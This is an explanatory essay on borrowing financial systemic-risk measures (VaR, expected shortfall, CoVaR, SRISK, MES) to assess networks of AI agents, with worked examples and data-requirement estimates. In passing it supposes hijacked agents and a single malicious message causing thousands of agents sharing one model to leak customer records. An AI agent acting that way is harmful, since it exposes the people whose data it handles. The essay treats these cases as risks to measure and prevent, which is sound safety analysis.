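# Financial systemic-risk measures as a template for assessing networks of AI agents

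## Why risk is measured for whole systems, and what an AI agent network is

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, rather than just one of its members. The term comes from finance, where the members are banks, insurers, investment funds and other firms that lend to one another and trade in the same markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists built or refined tools for estimating this risk. CoVaR estimates how much the whole financial system could lose when one institution is in distress. SRISK estimates how much capital each institution would lack in a general crash. Models of contagion trace how one failure causes others. System-wide stress tests apply the same adverse scenario to many firms at once.

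Companies now deploy AI programs that act on their behalf, and these programs increasingly deal with one another. A few researchers have proposed assessing the resulting networks with tools from the study of financial stability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is the most developed attempt so far. The tools were developed in response to a gap in how governments supervised banks, and whether they suit AI networks depends on what they were built to detect.

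### Supervising firms and supervising the system

Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly examined firms one at a time. They checked whether a bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, to cover the risks on its own books. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, called this the microprudential approach. It aims to make each institution unlikely to fail, chiefly to protect depositors. The macroprudential approach aims to limit the cost to the economy when significant parts of the financial system fail together. Crockett, who then headed the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention, while a macroprudential supervisor watches how the portfolio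 performs as a whole.

The difference matters because a collection of sound banks does not always make a sound system. Crockett raised two objections to relying on the soundness of each bank. This approach demands too much, because an economy can survive the occasional bank failure, and preventing every failure weakens market discipline. It may also achieve too little, because prudent conduct by each bank can add up to a bad result for all. In a recession, a single bank does well to tighten its lending standards, but if every bank does so, economic activity falls further and the loans already on their books get worse. Similarly, when banks sell assets into a falling market, each sale protects the seller but pushes the price down for everyone else.

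Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, describes how macroprudential and microprudential authorities would each set requirements for firms. A macroprudential authority works from the top down. It decides how large an extreme loss it will accept for the whole system, then sets each firm's requirements according to how much that firm adds to the loss. To do this, it needs to know which firms would suffer at the same time. A microprudential authority works from the bottom up, starting with the risk of each firm, and can ignore such correlations. It also treats risk as coming from outside the firms, whereas a macroprudential authority assumes that firms partly create risk by reacting to one another.

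Before 2008, banks in the United States and Europe bought similar securities whose value depended on American mortgages, and many financed them with short-term borrowing that they had to keep renewing. An examiner looking at one bank could find a good credit rating, varied assets and capital above the legal minimum, but could not see how many other banks held the same assets and would have to sell them in the same week. According to VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now*, such common exposures explain why institutions can fail together. Crockett had also observed that indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a financial cycle, when asset prices are high and banks set little aside for bad loans, so the records of individual firms look best shortly before the trouble starts.

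An official European expert group under Jacques de Larosière, a former governor of the Banque de France, blamed national regulators for paying too little attention to system-wide risk, according to Risk.net's article *De Larosiere calls for ECB to lead European macro supervision* (2009). In an interview for the *Financial Times* by Tait (2009), de Larosière said that better monitoring of the whole system could have prevented the crisis, though nobody can test that claim. Supervisors already had the idea, because Crockett and Borio had made their case years earlier, but most measures of system-wide risk came after the crash.

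Borio later divided the macroprudential task into two dimensions. The time dimension is how risk in the whole system builds up and recedes, and the cross-sectional dimension is how risk is spread among the system's members at a given moment. Both have counterparts in networks of AI agents. Most proposals so far concern the cross-sectional dimension, namely what the agents share and which agents can harm which others.

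### Two measures of extreme loss

The system-wide measures build on two older statistics that banks use for their own portfolios. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. A one-day VaR of 10 million dollars at the 95 percent level means that the bank expects to lose more than 10 million on at most one day in twenty. VaR carries no information about how much more. Expected shortfall (ES) fills that gap: it is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 5 percent. In symbols, for a loss *X* and a level τ such as 0.95,

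ES_τ(*X*) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u(*X*) d*u*, with *u* running from τ to 1.

An invented example shows why the choice between VaR and expected shortfall matters. A loan has a 4 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and otherwise loses nothing. Its VaR at the 95 percent level is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5 percent. Its expected shortfall at the same level is 80 dollars. This is the average loss over the worst 5 percent of cases, where four-fifths of the cases lose 100 dollars and the rest lose nothing.

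| Portfolio | VaR at 95% | Expected shortfall at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Two loans that default independently | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two loans that always default together | 0 | 160 |

If the loans are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84 percent. This exceeds 5 percent, so VaR rises from zero for each loan alone to 100 dollars for the pair. Expected shortfall instead falls when the loans are combined, from a total of 160 dollars (80 for each loan) to 103.20 dollars, because the two rarely default at once.

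Risk theorists call this property subadditivity. A measure ρ is subadditive if ρ(*X* + *Y*) ≤ ρ(*X*) + ρ(*Y*) for any two losses *X* and *Y*, so a merged portfolio never counts as riskier than the sum of its parts. Nagaraj and Lee describe subadditivity as the formal expression of diversification, the principle that spreading money over different risks makes extreme losses smaller relative to the total. It is one of four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, a concept Artzner and colleagues introduced in 1999. The others are that a larger loss never counts as less risky, that adding a certain loss raises the measure by that amount, and that doubling a position doubles its risk. Expected shortfall meets all four conditions, but VaR is not subadditive.

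The last row of the table, where the two loans always default together, is the most relevant to systems. Expected shortfall stays at 160, which correctly reflects the lack of diversification. VaR falls back to zero, so it ranks this pair as safer than the independent pair. A supervisor who relied on VaR at this level would reward the arrangement most likely to produce a joint failure.

Subadditivity compares the risk of two losses combined with their risks taken separately, so it assumes that combining them changes neither loss. This assumption is often safe in finance, because loans do not behave differently when they share a portfolio, but it can fail for AI agents, since two agents that begin to exchange messages may each do things that neither did before. The inequality still holds for the losses of the connected agents, but it guarantees nothing about how those losses compare with the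 ones an evaluator measured when the agents ran separately.

### AI agents and the networks they form

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It may search the web, edit files, run code, send messages or make payments, and a human may review its work late or not at all. An agent network is a set of agents that exchange messages, call one another or share tools and data. The agents may belong to one company that assigned each one its place in the network, or to dozens of firms that have had no contact with one another.

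*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A user asks agent A for a report on a company's finances. Agent A splits up the task and sends agent B to search for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates trends from the figures and the news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the analysis alone. Shared technical standards let agents from different makers cooperate in this way. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects them to each other.

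Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, may first emerge from such arrangements. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, published in December 2025 and since revised, a network of agents could be generally intelligent even though none of its members is. Most AI safety research is based on the expectation that AGI will arrive as one model from one developer. Their argument is partly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, narrower ones, which creates demand for software that routes each task to the right specialist. They also give technical reasons. Agents differ in the tools they can use and in their scaffolding, the surrounding program that gives a model its memory, instructions and order of work. Scaffolding that helps in one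 field often hinders in another, which pushes agents to specialise. Agents can also pass information to each other far faster than a firm's employees can.

On this account, how quickly such a network would form depends on the cost of connecting agents. High costs would keep it sparse, but if common standards make connection almost free, the network could grow dense before anyone has built safeguards for it. It might form gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks. Human specialists might be hired to supply some of the missing skills without setting the goals.

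All this is conjecture. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment and say their framework concerns a future large-scale network more than today's. The financial report example is also weaker than it looks, since a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter might well write the report by itself. The four agents need each other because each has only one of the required tools. The economic argument explains why networks of cheap specialists would exist, but they may mainly do more cheaply what one expensive model can already do. To support the stronger claim, a network would have to do things that the best single agent could not do with the same tools and budget.

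Even if the stronger claim fails, testing models one at a time can miss what they do together. Before releasing a model, developers measure what it can do, look for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. This works when the dangerous system is the one being tested. An evaluator who examined agents B, C and D in turn would correctly report that none of them can analyse a company, but would not learn what they do once agent A has found them. In an open network, no developer is responsible for the combination, no release date prompts a test, and the membership can change the day after one. Bank examiners before 2008 had the same problem, since their findings about each firm could be accurate and still miss the risk to the system. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching the network itself for signs of general ability, such as groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve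 alone.

### Danger and capability

A measure of an agent network could target either aggregate danger or collective capability, which discussions of multi-agent AI often conflate. Aggregate danger is the harm the network may cause, on average or in its worst cases. Collective capability is what its members can do together, including what none of them can do alone. One can be high while the other is low. Suppose ten thousand customer-service agents run on the same foundation model (a large general model that many products are built on), and a single malicious message can trigger a flaw in it. The agents can do nothing together that one of them can't do alone, but they could leak ten thousand sets of customer records in an afternoon. Conversely, a dozen research agents might jointly design a molecule that none of them could design alone, under containment (permissions, human review and the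 means to undo an action) strict enough to keep the expected harm small.

Most financial tools address danger by estimating how large losses become when many firms fail at once. VaR, expected shortfall and their system-wide successors don't measure what a group of banks could achieve by working together. A risk manager hopes that the risk of the whole will be less than the sum of the individual risks, and uses subadditivity to give credit for this. Someone looking for patchwork AGI wants to find the opposite case, in which a network can do more than the sum of its parts. A network that gains an ability may also gain a way to do harm, but a loss measure would reflect the change only once it appeared in loss data or an analyst had written it into a scenario.

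Danger itself is harder to express for agents than for banks. Nagaraj and Lee start with the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan: the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount outstanding. Their counterpart for one agent is

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius is the number of records, accounts or systems the action can reach. The probability depends on how long the agent works without review. If each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a chance of one in a thousand per step, 100 steps give 9.5 percent. Nagaraj and Lee add that at low *h* doubling the number of steps raises the probability more than proportionally, which is a slip: 200 steps give 18.1 percent, a little less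 than double.

The paper also warns against multiplying the three averages, because a successful attack makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the logs that would allow recovery and widens the agent's access at the same time. In its simulated example, the true expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the averages.

The analogy fails at the next step, where a bank covers unexpected losses with capital. This works for banks because losses and capital are both money. An agent may expose a customer's data, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no agreed way to convert these harms into one sum. Some of the harm is also irreversible, since a reserve fund cannot make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the danger of agents has to be measured with several numbers instead of one, and that irreversible harm has to be prevented because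 a buffer cannot absorb it. Anyone who applies expected shortfall to agents must therefore first choose a single kind of harm or accept a conversion rate that others may dispute.

### Who has proposed to borrow from finance

Existing proposals differ in what they borrow from finance. Tomašev and colleagues borrow market controls, suggesting circuit breakers that slow or halt agents when transactions surge, small taxes on messages between agents to discourage flooding, and insurance with premiums that rise with an agent's assessed risk. They do not adapt a formula such as expected shortfall, although their circuit breakers would need some indicator of system-wide risk to trigger them.

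In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) trace the term "systemic risk" to finance and apply it to interacting agents. They develop two scenarios, one in an electricity grid and one in social welfare, and derive a classification of risks from them. They argue that a financial collapse has a structure of interaction that probably occurs in no other field, so systemic risk always depends on the domain. Nagaraj and Lee take nearly the opposite view and hold that their mathematics applies regardless of the kind of harm. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because expected shortfall has the same definition for dollars and for hours of hospital downtime, while the links through which harm spreads and the records for estimating it differ from field to field.

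Only Nagaraj and Lee attempt to rebuild the measures themselves. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Board of Governors in Washington. Their monograph, dated August 22, 2026, is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. Its six chapters cover the risk of one agent, the risk of a fleet (their word for a population of agents considered together), runtime controls, deliberate attacks, and an arms race between attackers and defenders. They argue that adding more agents, detecting faults afterwards or reversing actions cannot remove the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible, and that only structural prevention can reduce it. They prove this within models whose assumptions they state, and they check most of the results by simulation. The numbers are illustrative, and none comes from a real deployment.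 Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating such numbers from operating data is the central problem they leave unsolved.

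## CoVaR: the system's loss when one member is in distress

VaR describes the losses of one institution and carries no information about what happens to the others at the same time. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, proposed a measure that adds this information. They circulated the first version in September 2008, the month in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system on the condition that one institution is in a given state, and "Co" stands for conditional. For an institution *i* in distress,

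Pr(*X*_sys ≤ CoVaR, given that *X*_i = VaR_q(*X*_i)) = *q*,

where *X*_i is the institution's loss, *X*_sys is the system's loss and *q* is a level such as 0.95. In words, when the institution loses exactly its VaR, the system's loss stays at or below CoVaR with probability *q*.

CoVaR alone reveals little about the institution, because the system can have a high VaR even while that institution is doing well. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore subtract the CoVaR that applies when the institution has a median week. The difference is ΔCoVaR:

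ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (institution at its VaR) − CoVaR (institution at its median).

CoVaR defines distress by how rare a loss is for a given bank rather than by how large it is. If an analyst instead set the threshold at a 10 percent loss for every bank, a cautious bank would reach it only in a catastrophe, when the rest of the system was also in trouble. The cautious bank would then look more dangerous than a reckless bank that loses 10 percent every few months.

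### From share prices to an estimate

To estimate CoVaR, Adrian and Brunnermeier define each firm's loss, *X*_i, as the percentage fall in the market value of its equity over a week, so a gain counts as a negative loss. Their sample covers 1,823 American banks, securities dealers, insurers and property companies that traded publicly between 1971 and mid-2013, each with at least 260 weeks of data. The system's loss is the average of the firms' losses, weighted by market value.

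They then run a quantile regression of the system's losses on the institution's losses. An ordinary regression draws a line through the average of the system's losses at each level of the institution's loss. A quantile regression at the 95 percent level draws a line with about 95 percent of the observations below it. It finds the intercept α and slope β that minimise the sum, over all weeks, of

*q* × (distance above the line) + (1 − *q*) × (distance below the line).

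At *q* = 0.95, a point above the line costs 19 times as much as a point equally far below it, so the best line runs high, with only about one point in twenty above it. CoVaR is the height of this line where *X*_i equals the institution's VaR. Since the median state lies on the same line, the intercept cancels:

ΔCoVaR = β × (VaR_q(*X*_i) − median of *X*_i).

Suppose the line has an intercept of 3 and a slope of 0.4, and the institution loses 12 percent in a distressed week and 1 percent in a median week. CoVaR is 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.8 percent in distress and 3.4 percent in the median state, so ΔCoVaR is 4.4 percentage points. To compare institutions of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the market value of the institution's equity. For a bank worth 50 billion dollars, the result is 2.2 billion dollars, which is useful for ranking banks but is not a forecast of losses.

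A fixed regression line would assume that risk stayed the same for four decades, so *CoVaR* adds the previous week's values of seven market indicators to the regressions for both the institution and the system. Three are changes in the three-month Treasury yield, in the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and in the extra interest that riskier companies pay. The other four are the gap between the short-term borrowing costs of banks and the government, the stock market's return, the return on property companies relative to the financial sector, and the volatility of share prices. The estimated VaR and CoVaR change from week to week with these indicators, while the slope β stays constant for each institution.

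At the 99 percent level, the average weekly VaR of a firm was 11.1 percent and the average ΔCoVaR was 1.17 percentage points. The two were only weakly related across firms, so a supervisor who ranked firms by VaR alone would have produced a different list. A special case shows why. If losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula reduces to

ΔCoVaR = *z*_q × ρ × σ_sys,

where *z*_q is a constant (1.645 at the 95 percent level), ρ is the correlation between the institution's losses and the system's, and σ_sys is the standard deviation of the system's losses. The institution's own volatility does not appear.

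### Reversing the condition

Exposure-ΔCoVaR reverses the roles, measuring the increase in an institution's own VaR when the whole system moves from its median state into distress. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns fluctuate mostly for reasons specific to the firm. A financial crisis would probably hurt the firm, but a week of losses at the firm is weak evidence of a crisis.

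If losses are normally distributed, exposure is *z*_q × ρ × σ_i, where σ_i is the firm's own standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.3 and standard deviations of 3 percent for the system and 15 percent for the firm, the firm's ΔCoVaR at the 95 percent level is 1.5 percentage points and its exposure is 7.4 percentage points. The correlation is the same in both directions, so the two figures differ only because the firm is more volatile than the system.

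An analyst can also condition one institution's losses on another's. *Conditional risk measures in a bipartite market structure* (Kley, Klüppelberg and Reinert, 2017) defines all three versions: the system's losses given a member's, a member's given the system's, and one member's given another's. In a network of AI agents, the pairwise version would show which agents tend to have high losses in the same hours.

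### Losses at or beyond VaR

Defining distress as a loss exactly equal to VaR captures only the mildest loss that counts as extreme, and that exact loss has zero probability when losses follow a continuous distribution. Girardi and Ergün (2013) therefore conditioned on losses equal to VaR or larger. This also lets an analyst check the estimate against past data by counting how often the system's loss exceeded CoVaR while the institution was in distress.

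*On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (Mainik and Schaanning, 2012) shows that the change matters most when dependence is strong. For normal losses with a mean of zero, the original CoVaR is proportional to ρ + √(1 − ρ²). It rises with correlation until ρ reaches 1/√2, about 0.71, and then falls, returning at a correlation of one to its value at zero. It falls because the institution's loss determines the system's loss more precisely as correlation rises, which leaves less uncertainty to produce very bad outcomes.

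Mainik and Schaanning also simulated ten million pairs of losses with a correlation of 0.9. When the institution lost its 95 percent VaR or more, the system's loss exceeded the original CoVaR 25 percent of the time. It exceeded Girardi and Ergün's version 5 percent of the time, as intended. Subtracting the median state, which gives ΔCoVaR, only partly fixes the original. ΔCoVaR rises steadily with correlation in the normal model, but Mainik and Schaanning found that it can fall as dependence strengthens in models with heavier tails, where extreme losses are more common. Copies of one AI model could fail at almost the same time, so an agent version of CoVaR should define distress as a loss at or beyond VaR.

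### When extreme losses seldom coincide

Two losses are asymptotically independent if the chance that one is extreme, given that the other is, falls to zero as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter. Jointly normal losses have this property at any correlation below one. The table gives the chance that the system has an extreme loss when the institution has one.

| Definition of extreme | Independent losses | Normal losses, correlation 0.5 | Ratio |
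|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 5 |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 13 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 54 |

As losses become more extreme, the chance that they occur together shrinks towards zero, but it keeps growing relative to what it would be if the losses were independent. An analyst who looked only at the limit would conclude that there was no contagion. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2025), in *Measuring risk contagion in financial networks with CoVaR*, object that the results of Kley and colleagues for this case often lead to estimates of zero, although some dependence remains in the tails.

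To measure what remains, Das and Fasen-Hartmann propose an extreme CoVaR index. They take a loss that one institution normally exceeds with a small probability γ, and ask how likely it becomes once another institution is in equally rare distress. As γ falls, this conditional probability shrinks roughly like γ raised to the power 1/index. Independent losses have an index of 1, and losses that stay linked however extreme they become have an infinite index. For normal dependence with correlation ρ, the index is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, a one-in-a-thousand loss has a conditional probability on the order of 0.001^(1/3), or one in ten. The exact figure in the table, 5.4 percent, differs because the index captures only the rate of decline.

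The opposite mistake is to assume that losses remain linked however extreme they become. *An Extreme Value Approach to CoVaR Estimation* (Nolde, Zhou and Zhou, 2022) presents a method for estimating CoVaR at extreme levels. According to *CoVaR under Asymptotic Independence* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2026), that method relies on the losses remaining linked and fails when they don't. In the example above, assuming this link would give a figure near 24 percent for the worst 0.1 percent of cases, where the true figure is 5.4 percent. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the dependence from the data.

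Both mistakes arise when an analyst extrapolates to losses rarer than those on record. Analysts of AI agents would normally have to extrapolate this way, because the harms that matter most have rarely or never occurred.

### What could stand in for market returns

The definition of CoVaR isn't specific to money, so the formula can stay as it is. But an AI agent has no share price, so an analyst would have to choose another data series that rises when the agent does badly. The candidates in the table are suggestions that would need testing on real logs.

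| Hourly series, per 1,000 actions | What it would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | Confirmed harms | Zero in most hours, and reviewers may confirm a harm weeks later |
| Blocked actions | Attempts that permissions or filters stopped | Depends on how strict the filters are, and misses attacks that get through |
| Error rate | Failed tool calls, rejected outputs and reversed changes | Plentiful, but most errors are harmless |

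The incident rate is closest to actual harm, but incidents can be too rare for ΔCoVaR to measure their effect. Suppose an agent has a confirmed incident in 2 percent of hours. Its VaR at the 95 percent level and its median are both zero, so ΔCoVaR is zero whatever its incidents do to the rest of the network. Conditioning on losses at or beyond VaR does not help, since every hour has a loss of zero or more. Error rates avoid the problem because they vary from hour to hour, but a network could have many errors and little harm. An operator who used them would need to check periodically that hours with many errors are also the hours with serious incidents.

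The system's loss could be the average error rate of all the other agents, weighted by how many actions each takes. Leaving out the agent under study matters more here than in finance. Adrian and Brunnermeier recalculated the system's return without the institution in question, and even for the largest firms the new series was more than 99 percent correlated with the old one. In a network of five equally active agents, each agent's error rate has a fifth of the weight in the average. Including the agent under study would therefore produce a regression slope of 0.2 even if the agents' errors were unrelated.

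For a network of AI agents, the lagged variables could include traffic, the mix of tasks and the time of day instead of interest rates and volatility. It is less clear whether to include outages at the company that supplies the underlying model, because controlling for them would remove a dependence that the agents share, which may be the risk the analyst is looking for.

### What distress would mean for an agent

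Under Adrian and Brunnermeier's rule, an agent would count as in distress during its own worst 5 percent or 1 percent of hours. This makes agents with different jobs comparable, since ten errors an hour may be routine for an agent that writes code but alarming for one that makes payments. However, a very reliable agent's worst hour may be harmless, and a hijacked agent may make no errors.

CoVaR, in its general definition, can be conditioned on any event, so an analyst could instead define distress as a state, such as the agent having been hijacked, having lost access to a tool or working from corrupted data. ΔCoVaR would then be the system's VaR during hours when the agent is in that state minus its VaR during normal hours. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the state may be far rarer for some agents than for others, which makes their scores hard to compare.

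### How much data the tails need

For a tail probability *p*, an institution is in distress in a share *p* of all periods, and CoVaR is defined as the loss that the system exceeds in a share *p* of those distress periods. Distress at the institution and a system loss above CoVaR therefore occur together in a share *p*² of all periods, however strong the dependence between institution and system. This is one period in 400 for a 5 percent tail and one in 10,000 for a 1 percent tail. The table applies this to an agent with hourly records.

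| | 5% tail | 1% tail |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of distress in 30 days | 36 | 7 |
| Hours of distress in which the system also exceeds CoVaR | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Record that would contain ten such hours | 4,000 hours (5.5 months) | 100,000 hours (11.4 years) |

Kley and colleagues think financial data alone contain too few observations to estimate risk measures at the 99 or 99.9 percent level, so they rely on extreme value theory. Wang and colleagues use samples of 5,000 observations in their simulations for a 5 percent tail. Collecting that many hourly records would take about seven months.

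Quantile regression needs less data because it fits its line to every period, not only the bad ones. Adrian and Brunnermeier's full sample spans 2,209 weeks, with 110 weeks in the 5 percent tail and 22 in the 1 percent tail. An hourly log would have as many observations after 92 days. But the method assumes that the same straight line holds from ordinary hours to the worst ones. If a failing agent does no damage until its errors overwhelm the people who review them, the line will be too flat in the worst hours.

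Counting hourly records also overstates the amount of evidence, because a six-hour outage adds six bad hours to the log but is a single event. Recording every minute would multiply the observations without adding new incidents. It could also hide contagion, because a failure that took ten minutes to spread would appear in different rows for different agents.

These requirements apply to a network that has been running for some time. Nagaraj and Lee give no measured value of tail dependence to start from.

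### Prices, versions and causes

Investors sell shares when they expect losses, so a ΔCoVaR estimated from share prices can rise before the losses occur. The ΔCoVaR of Lehman Brothers rose sharply in the summer of 2007, more than a year before its bankruptcy. An agent's log records only what has already happened, so a ΔCoVaR computed from agents' logs would probably rise later.

Even when risk is measured from share prices, it tends to be lowest shortly before a crisis, which is the problem Crockett described. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore also calculate a forward-ΔCoVaR, which predicts a firm's ΔCoVaR up to two years ahead. It uses the market indicators along with the firm's debt relative to equity, its reliance on short-term funding, its size and how long its shares have been highly valued. Comparable traits for an agent might be the breadth of its permissions, the number of agents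 it can call and how long it works without human review. An operator can record these before anything goes wrong, so this part of the method is more promising for agents than the basic measure. Working out how much weight each trait deserves would still require data on past losses from many agents.

Agents also change faster than banks. The 260-week minimum requires five years of data, but a developer may replace an agent's model, instructions or tools within weeks. If the analyst starts a new record for each version, few records will be long enough to estimate a 1 percent tail. Joining the records would mix in data from versions that no longer exist. Adrian and Brunnermeier do join the histories of merged firms, but banks merge far less often than developers update agents.

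Short records also tend to understate risk. When Adrian and Brunnermeier extended the data for two firms back to 1926, the longer series contained more extreme losses and gave a slightly higher ΔCoVaR. The two sets of estimates were 96 percent correlated, so the shorter series still tracked the rises and falls in risk. This is less reassuring for agents, because the shorter series covered more than forty years and several financial crises, whereas a two-month log might not contain one serious attack.

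ΔCoVaR shows association, not cause. It is high if an institution's failure damages the others, but also if something else damages them all. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008) introduced the measure in a staff report, and the 2014 revision of that report still described it as an institution's contribution to systemic risk, "in a non-causal sense". In the introduction to the final article, they describe it as the component of systemic risk that "comoves with the distress of a particular institution". They also advise regulators against using ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or as the basis for a tax on systemic risk.

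If a large bank splits into *n* identical smaller ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original. Adrian and Brunnermeier regard this as a strength, because small firms that all hold the same assets are dangerous as a group. Ten thousand customer-service agents running on one model would also receive the same high score, yet switching off any one of them would change almost nothing. To find out whether an agent causes failures in others, an operator would have to intervene, for example by pausing it or deliberately introducing a fault in a test environment, which a bank supervisor cannot do to a bank.

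## SRISK: the shortfall of each member in a system-wide crisis

CoVaR estimates the system's loss when one institution is in distress. Another family of measures starts with a system-wide crisis and estimates how badly each institution would fare. SRISK, the best known of these, expresses the result as a firm's capital shortfall, which a regulator can compare directly with the firm's balance sheet. AI agents have no balance sheet, so an SRISK for agents would first need a substitute for capital.

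### Losses on the system's worst days

A bank can find out which trading desk adds most to its extreme losses by averaging each desk's losses on the firm's worst days. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2017) applies the same calculation to the financial system, with banks in place of desks. A bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) is its average loss in periods when the system's loss is at or beyond the system's VaR. An analyst can estimate MES by averaging the bank's losses on the market's worst 5 percent of days.

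MES is "marginal" because it is the rate at which the system's expected shortfall rises as the bank's share of the system grows slightly. The system's expected shortfall is the sum of all banks' MES values, weighted by their shares.

MES uses the same distress event for every bank, whereas CoVaR uses a different one for each. MES also depends on a bank's own volatility. For normal losses with a mean of zero, MES at the 95 percent level is 2.06 × ρ × σ_i, where ρ is the bank's correlation with the system and σ_i is its standard deviation. If two banks both have a correlation of 0.3, and their standard deviations are 15 percent and 3 percent, their MES values are 9.3 percent and 1.9 percent, while ΔCoVaR would give them the same score.

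Acharya and colleagues base their approach on a model in which harm to the economy begins when the combined capital of all banks falls below a set fraction of their combined assets, and grows with each further dollar of missing capital. A bank that fails while its competitors are healthy does less damage, because they can take over its lending. Acharya and colleagues call the capital a bank would lack in a system-wide crisis its systemic expected shortfall. Their method for estimating it needs data from a past crisis.

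### From losses to missing capital

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, avoid that requirement by simulating the crisis, which they define as a fall of more than 10 percent in the stock market over one month. A firm's long-run marginal expected shortfall (LRMES) is the share of its equity value it would lose, on average, in such a month. To estimate LRMES, they fit a model of the firm's and the market's returns in which the volatilities and the correlation change from day to day. They then simulate many possible months, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10 percent, and average the firm's losses in them.

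The shortfall is then

SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*)*E*(1 − LRMES),

where *D* is the book value of the firm's debt, *E* is the market value of its equity today and *k* is the share of its assets that a prudent firm would hold as equity. Brownlees and Engle set *k* at 8 percent. They assume that the firm cannot renegotiate its debt in a crisis, so *D* stays the same while equity shrinks.

Suppose a bank has debt of 900, equity of 100 and an LRMES of 40 percent. It needs equity equal to 8 percent of its assets. Its assets are 1,000 today, so it needs 80 and has 20 to spare. In the crisis its equity falls to 60 and its assets to 960. It then needs 76.8, so it is 16.8 short. The formula gives the same result: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6 = 16.8. A bank with the same equity and LRMES but debt of only 500 would still have a surplus of 15.2 in the crisis.

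The shortfall depends heavily on *k*. The first bank's would be 7.2 at 7 percent and 36 at 10 percent. Brownlees and Engle based their 8 percent on what well-managed large banks held in normal times, and found that reasonable changes to it left the ranking of firms largely the same. SRISK is therefore easier to defend as a way to rank firms than as an estimate of what a bailout would cost.

For the system as a whole, Brownlees and Engle add up the firms' shortfalls and count any surplus as zero. One bank's surplus is unlikely to reach another during a crisis, because mergers and loans between banks become difficult. The Federal Reserve Board's FEDS Notes (2020) raises a related objection to the figure for a single firm, which is that SRISK counts surplus capital as a negative shortfall in the average. This generally biases the result downward, and replacing a negative result with zero afterwards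 doesn't remove the bias. For example, a bank might lack 30 in half of all crises and have 40 to spare in the other half. Its average shortfall is −5, so its SRISK becomes zero. If the surplus counted as zero from the start, the average would be 15.

### The same formula with a different shock

Jung, Engle and Berner (2021) replace the stock market crash with a climate scenario in *CRISK*. CRISK is a bank's expected capital shortfall if, for example, new carbon taxes sharply reduced the value of fossil fuel companies. Because such a shock has few precedents, they use the price of a portfolio of "stranded assets" as a proxy. According to V-Lab's *Climate Risk (CRISK)*, the portfolio puts 30 percent into a fund of energy companies and 70 percent into a coal fund, and bets against the stock market as a whole. Jung and colleagues estimate how strongly each bank's share price moves with this portfolio,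 and check the estimates against detailed loan records for large American banks.

Money and Banking's *Financial System Resilience* (2022) describes the stress as a 50 percent fall in the portfolio. If the example bank lost 25 percent of its equity in this stress, its CRISK would be 72 − 0.92 × 75 = 3. The bank has a surplus of 20 today, so the stress would worsen its position by 23, which is its marginal CRISK.

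CRISK shows that researchers can apply the formula to a shock that has not yet happened if they can already observe something correlated with it. An operator of AI agents might use short slowdowns at its model provider to estimate the effect of a long outage. But CRISK still applies the formula to banks with debt and equity, so it is not a precedent for applying it to agents.

### What carries over to agents

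MES doesn't require a capital figure and would be simple to compute for agents. An analyst would find the network's worst 5 percent of hours and average each agent's errors or incidents over those hours. If three agents average 12, 5 and 3 errors, the network's expected shortfall is 20 errors, and the first agent accounts for 12 of them.

MES also makes better use of a short record than CoVaR does, because it averages over all 36 of the network's worst hours in a 30-day log. Rare incidents cause fewer problems for MES too. If each of 50 agents independently has an incident in 2 percent of hours, about 64 percent of hours contain at least one incident, so the network has a clear set of worst hours. An agent that had an incident in any of those worst hours has an MES above zero, whereas its ΔCoVaR would be zero.

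However, those 36 hours may come from only two or three outages. A high MES also doesn't mean the agent caused the outages. For example, an agent that checks the work of all the others may record most of its errors when they send it bad data.

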